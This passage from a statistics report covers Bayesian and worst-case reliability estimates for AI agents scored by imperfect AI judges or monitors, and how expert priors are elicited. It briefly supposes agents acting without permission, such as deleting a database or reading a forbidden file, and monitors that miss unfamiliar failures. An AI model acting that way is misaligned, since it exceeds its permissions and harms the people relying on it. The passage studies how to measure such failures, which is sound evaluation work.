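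A single failure can greatly reduce worst-case confidence. Suppose one of the 1,000 runs in the earlier example fails. If the experts allow that π might be zero, the worst prior places the 90% at zero. A perfect agent could not have failed, so the worst-case confidence is zero and no number of later successes can restore it. The experts can prevent this by stating a lowest believable failure rate. With a minimum of 0.00001, confidence falls to about 19%, because an agent that good would have been very unlikely to fail. To support one claim about cars, a record with one fatality would need to cover 3.9 billion miles in the worst case, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior.

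### When clean runs stop helping

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for a small chance that they are not. In its main example, the analyst assigns a 5% probability that successes and failures each come in clusters and another 5% that they alternate more than chance predicts. As tests without failures accumulate, worst-case confidence rises to a peak, then falls towards zero.

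The same thing happens in the example of the agent with a perfect judge if the engineer gives just 1% probability to clustering:

| Clean runs | Worst-case confidence, independent runs | Worst-case confidence, 1% chance of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 20,000 | over 99.99% | 92.4% |
| 50,000 | over 99.99% | 37.8% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 0.4% |

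The worst prior puts the 1% on an agent whose failure rate is just above 0.001 and whose runs either all succeed or all fail. This agent has a 99.9% chance of a clean record, no matter how long the test is. An agent that fails independently at a rate of 0.0001 has only about a 0.005% chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure. After enough clean runs, the first agent becomes the better explanation.

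Salako and Zhao point out ordinary ways to get a record of all successes or all failures, even though an agent that always succeeds or always fails sounds far-fetched. The test cases might all be easy, or the procedure that decides whether a run failed might be faulty. An AI judge that cannot recognise some kind of failure will miss it on every run. More runs can't expose this problem, but a human audit might.

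Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found two situations in which confidence does not collapse. The first is when the software might have no faults at all. If the engineer's 90% confidence were in a failure rate of exactly zero, confidence in the example would level off at 98.9%. Salako and Zhao think a simple reactor protection system could be fault-free, but they do not expect this of vehicle software that relies on machine learning. The second is when a few tests fail. A system whose runs all have the same outcome cannot produce both successes and failures, so a few early failures can eventually leave more confidence than no failures would.

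Even a tiny doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper limit on a system's failure rate. In one example, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the analyst can be at least 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.000047. With a 0.35% prior probability of clustering, the limit at the same confidence rises to 0.1, over 2,000 times higher.

### Adding more beliefs

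Experts who can defend more than one belief get a stronger result. Suppose the engineer is also 98% sure that π is at most 0.001. At most 2% of the prior can now lie above the claimed bound, down from 10%. With a perfect judge, 1,000 clean runs then give a worst-case confidence of 99.1%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the worst-case probability that the software will get through its next runs without failing, given any number of such beliefs and tests with or without failures. As experts give probabilities for finer and finer intervals of the failure rate, their partial prior gets closer to a full distribution, and the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

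The paper also shows how much the required testing can depend on the shape of a full prior. Under a flat prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough for about 99% confidence that the next 46 runs will succeed. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three intervals and looked for the worst prior that matched them. The number of tests required rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they placed the intervals. An analyst who chose the flat prior for convenience would therefore have skipped almost 90% of the testing because of assumptions about the prior's shape within the intervals.

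### Missing details in the data

A worst-case analysis can still be too optimistic if the data leave out something important. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a vehicle should carry on or intervene. It can err by intervening unnecessarily or by failing to intervene when necessary. Some logs record which error occurred, while others record only that the monitor made one.

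In their illustrative example, experts are 90% sure that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors in ten billion decisions, and a regulator requires 95% confidence in the final claim. If the monitor makes no errors, both kinds of log give the same answer. After one error, the answers can differ greatly. Suppose the monitor has already made about 900 billion correct decisions. If the experts are certain that neither kind of error is rarer than one in 10^15 decisions, the monitor needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence with the detailed log. With the less detailed log, it appears to need about a thousandth as many. If the experts can set a minimum only for the combined rate of both kinds of error, no number of further correct decisions is enough with the detailed log.

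The analyst with the detailed log can consider a worse prior, one that puts the experts' 90% on a monitor that makes almost all its errors by intervening too often. If the error in the log is a failure to intervene, it is strong evidence against that monitor, which then loses most of its 90% probability. The other log doesn't show which kind of error occurred, so the evidence against the monitor looks weaker.

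Reporting the worst posterior therefore guarantees caution only for the data and statistical model the analyst used. Salako and Muhammad recommend that analysts with incomplete logs calculate the worst case for every possible combination of errors and report the lowest result. Their analysis assumes the labels in the log are correct, so it does not cover errors that nobody noticed.

### Priors that nobody holds

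One objection is that worst-case priors are absurd as opinions. In the first example, the prior allows only two failure rates, exactly 0.0001 and just above 0.001, which no engineer believes. The worst-case prior also changes with the test results, so nobody could have chosen it in advance.

Salako and Muhammad reply that these two-point priors only show how low the answer can go without contradicting the engineer's actual belief, the 90%, and are not meant to describe anyone's beliefs. This reply is convincing for a claim such as "confidence is at least 95.7%", because the claim holds for every prior that agrees with the engineer, including the sensible ones. An engineer who finds the result too low can give a reason to exclude the worst prior, and that reason becomes another stated belief.

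The reply does not show that a developer should act as if the worst case were true. Most reasonable priors consistent with the engineer's judgments give a confidence well above 95.7%, so a developer who required 97% might reject an agent that nearly everyone would accept. That risk may be acceptable for a reactor but not for an agent that sorts email.

A more serious weakness is that the worst-case calculation takes the engineer's 90% as given, although that figure is an opinion. If the engineer should have been only 80% sure, 1,000 clean runs with a perfect judge give a worst-case confidence of 90.8%. If the right figure was 50%, the same runs give 71%. Salako and Muhammad suggest letting experts give a range for such probabilities, and the lower end would determine the answer here. Someone still has to choose that lower end, and in this example it affects the answer more than the 1,000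 runs do.

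## What the data can correct and what stays with the prior

Advocates and critics of expert priors disagree first about what happens when the experts are wrong. In most statistical problems, enough data will outweigh a poor prior. But when the data do not identify the failure rate, they correct only some of the errors in the prior.

### Dividing the unknowns in two

Gustafson offers a way to tell which mistakes will last. He rewrites the unknowns as two parts, which we can call φ and ψ. The first part, φ, completely determines the distribution of the data. Once φ is fixed, ψ makes no difference to what anyone observes. With a single judge, φ is the flag rate p, and ψ consists of the sensitivity S and the specificity C. Bayes' theorem then splits into two statements:

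f(φ | data) ∝ f(data | φ) f(φ)

f(ψ | φ, data) = f(ψ | φ)

The first statement describes ordinary updating. As data accumulate, beliefs about φ settle on the true value, and the prior for φ stops mattering. The second statement means that the data do not change beliefs about ψ for a given φ, however large the sample.

Overall beliefs about ψ can still shift, because the prior usually links ψ to φ. Gustafson calls this indirect learning. For example, if a judge raises no false alarms, its flag rate equals its sensitivity times the failure rate, so the flag rate cannot exceed the sensitivity. If the judge flags 60% of runs, the analyst can rule out any sensitivity below 60% without any labels. Once the analyst knows the flag rate exactly, indirect learning can add nothing more.

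In the running example, a judge flags 2% of an agent's runs. Suppose the experts are sure that the judge raises no false alarms (C = 1). They treat all failure rates π from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and all sensitivities S from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. With unlimited data, the analyst would know that the flag rate p is exactly 2%. Since p = πS, the failure rate must be 0.02/S, which is between 2% and 4%.

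Within that range, the posterior density is proportional to 1/π, so it is twice as high at 2% as at 4%. This is because at a higher failure rate, a narrower range of judge sensitivities would produce a flag rate very close to 2%. For example, a flag rate between 1.99% and 2.01% requires a sensitivity between 79.6% and 80.4% if the agent fails on 2.5% of runs, but between 53.1% and 53.6% if it fails on 3.75%. The second range is only two thirds as wide, so it contains two thirds as much of the prior.

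The posterior has a mean of 2.9%, a median of 2.8% and a 95% credible interval of 2.0% to 3.9%. The 5,000 runs the developer actually has give an interval from 1.9% to just over 4.2%, so they already provide most of the information this design can ever give. The data also indirectly lower the judge's expected sensitivity a little, from 75% to 72%.

Now suppose the judge actually catches only 10% of failures, so the agent fails on 20% of its tasks. The judge still flags 2% of runs, and the analyst would still report a failure rate of about 2.9%, even with five million runs. Analysts can often detect a wrong model by its poor fit to the data, but this one fits perfectly because a failure rate of 2.9% and a sensitivity of 69% also predict a flag rate of 2%.

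A prior without the experts' hard limit of 0.5 can cause the same problem. The beta(8, 2) prior allows every sensitivity above zero, but gives a probability of only one in 12 million that the sensitivity is 10% or less. Even unlimited data would raise that probability to only about one in 1.4 million.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs would expose the mistake quickly. If the agent fails on 20% of its tasks and the judge catches 10% of the failures, about 18% of the unflagged runs are failures. A reviewer who read 20 of these runs would expect to find three or four failures, whereas the experts' prior implies fewer than one.

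Gustafson also uses the split to calculate the typical error of an estimate. The mean squared error is the square of a permanent bias plus a variance that is inversely proportional to the sample size. If the true sensitivity in the running example is 80% and the true failure rate is 2.5%, the estimate tends towards 2.9%, a bias of 0.4 points. The typical error is about 0.5 points with 5,000 runs and still 0.4 points with 500,000.

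### When a rough prior beats an identified design

A permanent bias may justify changing the study so that the data identify the unknowns, for instance by giving two tests to two populations with different prevalences. Gustafson ran simulations to compare this design with using a rough prior. In each simulation, 2,000 people take two tests whose errors are independent.

One analysis treats them as a single population, so the data do not identify the prevalence. It relies on a beta(18, 4) prior for all four error rates, with a mean of 82% and a 95% range of about 64% to 95%. This prior expresses the vague opinion that both tests are good but not perfect. The other analysis divides the people into two groups whose prevalences differ by seven percentage points. This identifies the unknowns, so the analysis can use flat priors. Gustafson also tried another rough prior, beta(10, 1), and combined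 the two-group design with beta(18, 4).

He compared the analyses in two settings. In one, 30% of people have the condition, both sensitivities are 80%, and the specificities are 75% and 90%. In the other, 15% have it, the sensitivities are 95% and 90%, and the specificities are 65% and 85%. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points and the coverage of intervals meant to contain the truth 80% of the time.

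| Analysis | Prior on error rates | Error, 30% prevalence | Coverage, 30% prevalence | Error, 15% prevalence | Coverage, 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One population | beta(18, 4) | 1.9 | 100% | 7.6 | 4% |
| One population | beta(10, 1) | 3.7 | 100% | 5.4 | 91% |
| Two groups | flat | 6.4 | 93% | 13.3 | 23% |
| Two groups | beta(18, 4) | 2.1 | 98% | 7.2 | 6% |

At 30% prevalence, the unidentified model with a rough prior had less than a third of the error of the identified model with flat priors. The identified model relies on differences between two groups to estimate the error rates, and these differences were small. The first test's positive rate differed by only 3.9 points between the groups, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Adding the rough prior to the identified model cut its error from 6.4 points to 2.1, so most of the gap between the two models came from the prior.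 Gustafson concludes that in this setting good estimates depend mainly on a reasonable prior and identification matters little.

The prior was close to the truth in that setting but not at 15% prevalence, because beta(18, 4) gives only about a 3% chance that a specificity is 65% or lower. The first test was positive for 44% of people, most of them false positives, and the analysis counted too many of these as real cases. Its prevalence estimates averaged about 22%, which was 7.4 points too high. Its 80% intervals averaged only 11 points wide, so they nearly always missed the true prevalence. A larger sample would have narrowed them slightly but not moved them closer to the true value.

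The other rough prior, beta(10, 1), gave 91% coverage in the same setting. An expert who thought the tests were "good but not perfect" could easily have chosen either prior. Vague knowledge may therefore be enough to beat a weak design, but it does not reliably give intervals with their nominal coverage.

The advantage of the rough prior also depends on how similar the groups are. When Gustafson drew the two prevalences at random between 0% and 100%, so that they usually differed a lot, the identified model with flat priors did about as well as the rough priors or better. When he also drew the error rates from beta(10, 1), the identified model's typical error was 2.5 points, compared with 4.3 and 4.7 for the two rough priors.

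A model can have as many free frequencies as unknowns and still not be identified. When two tests' errors may be correlated, adding a third population gives nine unknowns and nine free frequencies. Hanson and Johnson proved in 2005 that this model is still not identified, as Gustafson (2009) explains in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*. Gustafson also notes that in the unidentified models he had studied, the posterior with unlimited data was often narrower than people might expect.

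### Right on average, wrong for a particular judge

An 80% interval that contains the truth 4% of the time is consistent with Bayesian theory and need not mean the calculations are wrong. The theory guarantees correct coverage only on average over many problems whose true values follow the prior, not for any one set of true values.

If we draw many true values from the prior and generate a dataset from each, the true values that produced any given dataset follow the posterior for that dataset. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior, so it contains the truth in 95% of those cases. The same holds for every dataset, and therefore on average across all of them. The argument works for any sample size and does not require identification.

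But for a fixed truth, Gustafson (2011) shows in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* that coverage tends to either 0% or 100% as the sample grows without limit. In the running example, the 95% interval for the failure rate settles at about 1.02 to 1.97 times the flag rate. It contains the truth only if the judge's sensitivity is between about 51% and 98%. If judges' sensitivities are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, only about 5% of judges fall outside those limits, so average coverage is still about 95%.

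An interval can miss the truth even when the true values are within the experts' ranges. Gustafson considers a test that is positive for 25% of people, with priors that spread its sensitivity evenly over 70% to 100% and its specificity evenly over 90% to 100%. If the true values are 73% and 97%, the coverage of a 90% interval tends to 100% as the sample grows. If they are 72% and 98%, it tends to 0%, though very slowly. The interval fails in the second case because the sensitivity is near the bottom of its range while the specificity is near the top, though either value alone might not have caused a miss.

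When the prior is somewhat wrong, average coverage depends on how wrong it is. In his 2005 simulations, Gustafson drew the true error rates from either beta(18, 4) or beta(10, 1) and analysed the data as a single population with each prior in turn. When the prior matched the distribution of the true rates, the 80% intervals had 77% and 82% coverage, differences from 80% that chance could explain. When it did not match, coverage was 90% in one case and 62% in the other. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) warns that average coverage may move rapidly away from its intended level as the prior departs from the process that generates the true values.

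The average is of limited use to a developer who relies on the same judge in every evaluation. If that judge catches only 10% of failures, the analysis above will underestimate the failure rate every time, so the errors won't cancel out. The 95% coverage is useful to someone who evaluates many agents with many different judges and knows roughly how good such judges tend to be.

### What wrong priors do to estimates

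Neath and Samaniego found that when the data do not identify a quantity, the posterior estimate can be further from the truth than the prior estimate, even as the sample grows to infinity.

With the running example's priors, data can make the estimate worse. Before any data, the expected failure rate is 50%. Suppose the agent fails on 45% of runs and the judge catches 55% of failures, so it flags 24.75% of runs. With unlimited data, the estimate moves to 35.7%, and the error grows from 5 points to 9, although both true values lie within the experts' ranges. The judge flags fewer runs than the experts expected, and this mostly lowers the estimated failure rate, because the prior left much more room for low failure rates than for low sensitivities. However, Neath and Samaniego studied a model with two unknowns and concluded that updating tends to help overall.

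The harm from a wrong prior depends partly on how narrow it is. McDonald and Hodgson (2018), in *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence*, simulated three tests for bovine tuberculosis on 875 badgers, 24% of them infected. They then changed the prior for one error rate at a time, keeping it narrow but centering it on a wrong value.

| Priors | Estimated prevalence (true value 24%) | 95% credible interval |
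|---|---|---|
| Narrow and accurate | 24.8% | 19.4–30.8% |
| Vague | 20.9% | 12.9–31.1% |
| One sensitivity 20 points too low | 27.4% | 22.6–32.7% |
| The same sensitivity 20 points too high | 19.6% | 15.2–24.9% |
| One specificity 20 points too low | 20.6% | 16.1–25.9% |
| The same specificity 6 points too high | 28.9% | 24.7–33.8% |

All four wrong priors gave slightly narrower intervals than the accurate priors did, so interval width did not show whether a prior was right. The smallest mistake, six percentage points on one specificity, caused the largest error and the only interval that excluded the true value. About three quarters of the badgers were healthy, so a small change in the assumed false-positive rate reclassified many animals.

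Three independent tests are enough to identify this model, so a large enough sample would correct the priors, but the sample of 875 was too small. The vague priors avoided the bias of the wrong ones, but with them the computation could settle on a completely different solution unless McDonald and Hodgson started it from realistic values.

A wide prior is safer than a narrow one even if its centre is wrong. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) simulated two tests on 1,000 people and estimated how much the second test improves on the first. The first test had 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The improvement score, which rises when the second test makes doctors more confident about who is ill and who is healthy, had a true value of 0.30.

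When Ling and colleagues fixed these at 80% and 92.5%, the estimates were too low by 0.17 on average, and none of the 95% intervals from 1,000 simulated datasets contained the truth. Wide priors centred on the same wrong values barely reduced the average error, to 0.16, but 99% of the intervals contained the truth because they were five times as wide.

### Which beliefs matter most

The decomposition also shows that experts should focus on ψ, where their opinions can determine the answer, rather than on quantities the data will reveal anyway.

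Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*, show how large the difference can be. They simulated 20,000 people, 1% of whom had a disease. Each person took two tests, and a gold standard settled the diagnosis of everyone with at least one positive result. The tests had sensitivities of 90% and 95%. The researchers then gave the model good priors for some of the error rates and flat priors for the rest:

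| Quantity (true value) | Informative priors on the specificities only | Informative priors on the sensitivities only |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (1%) | 1.33% (0.93–3.77%) | 0.99% (0.89–1.10%) |
| First test's sensitivity (90%) | 50% (3–96%) | 90% (85–95%) |
| First test's specificity (95%) | 94.8% (94.0–95.2%) | 95.0% (94.7–95.3%) |

Good priors on the specificities left the sensitivities almost unknown. About 19,800 of the 20,000 people were healthy, and the gold standard identified every false positive, so the data alone determined the specificities accurately. But nobody checked the people who were negative on both tests, so the data could not determine how many of them were ill. Good priors on the sensitivities gave an accurate prevalence, but the data added almost nothing to those priors. The prior for the first test's sensitivity ran from 85% to 95%, and the posterior interval was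 the same.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from 5,727 people who took two screening tests for colorectal cancer and large polyps. Doctors examined everyone who was positive on either test and confirmed 29 cases. The researchers repeated the analysis with different priors for the tests' sensitivities:

| Prior for the two sensitivities | Prevalence | 95% credible interval | First test's specificity |
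|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 0–100% | 1.02% | 0.44–17.9% | 98.1% |
| Pessimistic, at least 10% | 1.30% | 0.56–3.23% | 98.1% |
| From an expert and earlier studies, at least 50% and 60% | 0.65% | 0.43–0.95% | 98.1% |
| Optimistic, at least 80% | 0.55% | 0.38–0.75% | 98.2% |

Moving from the optimistic prior to the pessimistic one hardly changes the estimated specificity but more than doubles the estimated prevalence. An evaluation of an AI agent has the same structure if reviewers read only the flagged transcripts, so the developer needs an expert's opinion on how many failures the judge misses.

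### Should an analyst weight the values that fit?

In the running example, every failure rate from 2% to 4% fits the data and the assumptions equally well. A Bayesian analyst nevertheless reports that the rate is as likely to be between 2% and 2.8% as between 2.8% and 4%. An analyst who favours bounds would report only the 2% to 4% range. They disagree about whether the Bayesian's extra detail is informative.

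When the data can only narrow the failure rate to a range, frequentists and Bayesians report different intervals. A frequentist wants a confidence set that contains the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. With 5,000 runs, a simple confidence set spans about 1.6% to 4.8%, which is the range from 2% to 4% with an allowance for sampling error at both ends. As the sample grows, this set shrinks towards 2% to 4%. The shortest 95% Bayesian credible set instead tends to 2.0% to 3.9%, which leaves out the highest failure rates that fit the data.

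Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that this difference is general. In large samples, the credible sets with the highest posterior density exclude part of the estimated identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond its boundaries. The data do not justify this exclusion. If the judge catches only 50.5% of failures, the failure rate is 3.96%. The credible set from 5,000 runs may still contain this rate, but with enough runs the set becomes too narrow to include it.

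Gustafson (2011) defends the weighting in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*. He measures the posterior density an analysis puts on the true value, averaged over true values drawn from the prior, and compares this with an analysis that treats every value in the identified set as equally likely. One of his examples is a randomised trial in which some patients would never take the drug and others would always take it, whatever they were told to do. The trial therefore cannot show how the first group would respond to the drug or how the second would fare without it. In this example and another, the Bayesian density at the true value was typically 10% to 15% higher than with simpler ways of weighting the range.

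The same calculation gives a gain of only about 2% for the running example, because the 1/π curve is fairly flat between 2% and 4%. If the true rate is near 4%, the Bayesian density at that rate is 28% lower than the density under equal weighting. Nearly all of the useful information in that prior comes from its lower limit on sensitivity, which an analyst who reports bounds would also use.

Gustafson also found that the Bayesian analysis kept its advantage when the true values did not follow the analyst's prior, even under a large mismatch. But he varied only the proportions of patients who follow or ignore their instructions, which unlimited data would reveal anyway. The data can never correct the prior for the unobservable responses, and he kept that prior correct throughout, so the result does not show what happens when it is wrong.

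Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting the estimated identified set, and the prior over the values inside it, alongside any credible set. This seems the best way to handle the dispute, since a reader who distrusts the prior's weighting can ignore it. A Bayesian can also estimate the identified set itself without weighting the values inside it. In the running example, a Bayesian would put a prior on the flag rate alone, update it, and convert each plausible flag rate p into the range from p to 2p. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) shows that the prior's influence on such a set disappears in large samples, so the credible set for the range agrees with the frequentist confidence set. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) lists several other Bayesian methods that meet the frequentist standard.

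The weights matter more when the range alone does not settle a decision. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) favours bounds but acknowledges that a single decision may require a rule for choosing under ambiguity, such as preparing for the worst case. It suggests that analysts who are comfortable using more prior information could add a prior, or a set of priors if they do not want to commit to one.

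Comparing several priors takes little extra work. As *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014) points out, the analyst can fit the identified part of the model once and then combine the result with as many priors on the rest as necessary. For the running example with unlimited data and no false alarms, four priors on sensitivity give these results:

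| Prior on sensitivity | Failure rates that fit | Mean | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate is below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even between 0.5 and 1 | 2–4% | 2.9% | 2.0–3.9% | 100% |
| beta(80, 20) | 2–100% | 2.5% | 2.3–2.8% | over 99.9% |
| beta(8, 2) | 2–100% | 2.7% | 2.1–4.2% | 99% |
| Even between 0.1 and 1 | 2–20% | 7.8% | 2.1–18.9% | 40% |

If an agent's failure rate has to be below 5%, the first three priors would support releasing it, but the last would not. The priors differ mainly in how much probability they give to the judge missing most failures, and no number of flags can show whether it does. Beta(80, 20) gives the narrowest interval because it represents the most past experience with the judge.

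Such comparisons can still leave out an important source of error. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) uses an AI judge to estimate how often language models disclose that they are AI. To test how the judge's mistakes might affect the results, the paper draws many pairs of error rates from distributions built from human labels and applies each pair to every group of responses. This allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy, but two problems remain however many pairs are drawn. The method assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all groups. The judge's predictions also influenced which responses the humans labelled, so the paper cautions that the distributions may not describe the judge's errors in general.

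## How priors on prevalence and sensitivity are elicited

In the running example, the probability that the agent fails on fewer than 5% of its tasks was 40% under one prior on the judge's sensitivity and at least 99% under three others. The same expert beliefs could produce more than one of these priors, depending on what the analyst asks and how. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning what experts believe into probability distributions. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 elements of such a procedure, from choosing the quantities to combining several experts' answers into one distribution.

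### Deciding exactly what to ask

An estimate of a judge's sensitivity means little unless the expert says which failures it covers. "What share of failures does it catch?" is a better question than "How good is the judge?", which has no numerical answer, but it is still vague. Two engineers with the same views about the judge could answer 95% and 40% because one is imagining an agent that deletes a database and the other an agent that quietly reads a file it should have left alone. Sensitivity can be much lower for unfamiliar kinds of failure, as OpenAI found with its monitor.

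A usable question specifies the failures, the setting, the judge and the standard of truth. For the running example, it might be: "Of all the runs in this evaluation in which a careful human reviewer would say that the agent acted without permission, what percentage will the judge flag, using its current instructions?" The question should also ask about a quantity the experts are used to thinking about. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that asking about a transformed version of a familiar quantity makes the task much harder. If reviewers usually talk about how many failures a judge misses, the analyst should ask what percentage it misses and subtract that from 100% to get the sensitivity.

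The experts then need to see the same evidence, because people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily, such as a recent embarrassing miss. The University of Sheffield's *Evidence dossier template* is meant to limit this by collecting the relevant studies in one document, which the experts check for gaps before the meeting.

### Asking for a range

Numbers mentioned in a question can shift people's estimates towards them. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, asked people on his training courses how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 people answered the questions in each order. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on average to both. An analyst who first asks whether the sensitivity is above 90% will probably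 get higher figures than one who starts with 50%. All five protocols that Soares and colleagues review therefore advise asking for the lower and upper limits first, because experts who start with a best estimate would anchor on it and tend to give too narrow a range.

People also have trouble interpreting the "95%" in a 95% range. O'Hagan asked a small group how long a taxi driver should allow for a journey to Heathrow Airport that usually takes 33 minutes. Some people first gave a time they were 95% confident would be enough, while others first gave a time they were "almost sure" would be enough. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes, so they seem to have taken both phrases to mean "very likely".

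To avoid extreme probabilities, the analyst can ask the expert for the value that the sensitivity is equally likely to be above or below, then for the values that split the lower and upper halves in the same way. Alternatively, the analyst can divide the scale into boxes and have the expert distribute a fixed number of chips among them, which requires little statistical training. But the choice of boxes matters, because people tend to spread their chips too evenly. When O'Hagan asked how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, one group gave an average probability of 7.7% to a single box for "less than 60". A second group saw the same outcomes split into two boxes and gave them 10.4% in total. The sample was small, though earlier experiments had found the same tendency.

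Eliciting priors for rare failures takes extra care. Hanea and Nane note that experts sometimes put the 5th percentile of a very small percentage at 0%, which would mean a one-in-twenty chance that the rate is zero or less. They suggest that thinking in frequencies, such as one run in 1,000 or one in 100,000, may help.

### From a range to a beta distribution

Suppose the expert's 95% range for the sensitivity is 65% to 95%, as the McGill panel's was for serology. The analyst wants a beta distribution that represents it. For a mean m and a standard deviation s, the two parameters are

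a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

a = m(a + b)

The rule that Joseph and colleagues used for the refugees gives a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.30/4 = 0.075. The width is divided by four because a 95% range covers roughly two standard deviations on either side of the mean. This gives a + b = 0.16/0.005625 − 1 = 27.4, so a = 22.0 and b = 5.5.

The resulting beta(22, 5.5) has a 95% range of 63% to 92%, which differs slightly from the expert's range. It gives sensitivities above 95% a probability of less than 1%, whereas the expert gave them 2.5%. An analyst who matches the two ends of the range instead gets approximately beta(19, 4), which has a mean of 83%. Joseph and colleagues say that the two methods usually give very similar priors, and here the difference is small.

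Misunderstanding "95%" distorts the prior more. If the expert's range has only an 80% chance of containing the true value, the standard deviation should be about 12 percentage points instead of 7.5, and the prior should carry as much information as about 11 past cases instead of 27.

### Checking the prior with the expert

Few people can say offhand whether their opinion is worth 27 cases, so the analyst has to make the number concrete, for example by asking, "Suppose a reviewer finds ten failures and the judge has caught only five of them. What would you now think its sensitivity is?" Under a beta(22, 5.5) prior, the answer is 72%. An expert who says 60% is giving their prior knowledge the weight of only five cases, which corresponds to a beta(4, 1) prior with a 95% range from 40% to 99%. This expert's original range and reaction to the new data contradict each other, and the analyst should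 ask which one to change.

The analyst can also check several answers together by calculating the flag rate they imply. If the experts expect a failure rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the judge would flag 6.5% of runs, and about three quarters of those flags would be false alarms. Experts who find that implausible have to revise at least one of the three figures, and they should do so before they see the real flag rate. If they adjust their beliefs to fit it, the analysis will use the same data twice, once in the prior and again in the likelihood.

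### SHELF: discussing until the group has one distribution

Most analysts consult several experts but need one prior. Suppose one expert thinks the judge catches about 15% of failures, with a 90% range of 5% to 25%, and another thinks it catches about 50%, with a range of 40% to 60%. The main protocols would handle this disagreement quite differently.

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a package of documents, templates and software by Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. A SHELF workshop runs as follows:

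1. Each expert makes private judgements about the quantity.
2. A facilitator, who knows about elicitation and runs the meeting, fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows them to the group.
3. The experts explain their reasons and discuss why they differ.
4. The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. The facilitator fits a distribution to that judgement, and the group checks it.

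The method uses an imaginary observer because experts who still disagree can often accept a description of their disagreement. If the expert who said 15% knows of an audit that the other had never seen, the observer would lean towards 15%. If both have good reasons, the observer's distribution should be wide enough to include both views.

O'Hagan acknowledges the risks of group discussion. Junior people may defer to senior ones, a forceful speaker may dominate, and seeking agreement may itself produce overconfidence. How well the discussion works therefore depends heavily on the facilitator.

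### Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by their record

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst tests experts on seed questions rather than requiring them to agree. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or will soon know them, and the experts do not. For an AI judge, a seed question could be what share of failures the judge caught in an earlier audit that the experts have not seen. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for an elicitation with up to 35 questions of interest.

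Each expert separately gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. If the experts' probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers will fall below their 5th percentiles, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The calibration score measures how far the results depart from this pattern. With M seed questions, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true answers in the four intervals, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares. The analyst calculates

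2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score. With ten questions, an expert whose true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 into the four intervals scores 0.83, the highest score possible with ten. An expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3 has missed the truth with six of ten 90% ranges and scores about 0.002.

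A second score measures how informative the answers are, meaning how much they differ from an even spread over all plausible values. Narrow ranges usually score well. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The final prior is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Calibration dominates the product, so even if the overconfident expert in this example were twice as informative as the other, that expert would get less than half a percent of the total weight.

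With so few questions, small differences in the calibration score mean little. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical ranges for ten questions. One also gets four medians exactly right, but the scoring rule puts exact hits in the lower interval, so this expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83. The model also assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones, which is more plausible when the two sets of questions closely resemble each other.

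### IDEA: estimating, discussing and estimating again

In *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues present IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") for conservation and natural resource management. The experts first give private estimates. The facilitator shows everyone the anonymous results, and the group discusses them, partly to find out whether people have understood the question differently. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, so the experts can learn from each other without having to agree. The analyst averages the second estimates, usually with equal weights, but can use performance weights if seed questions are available.

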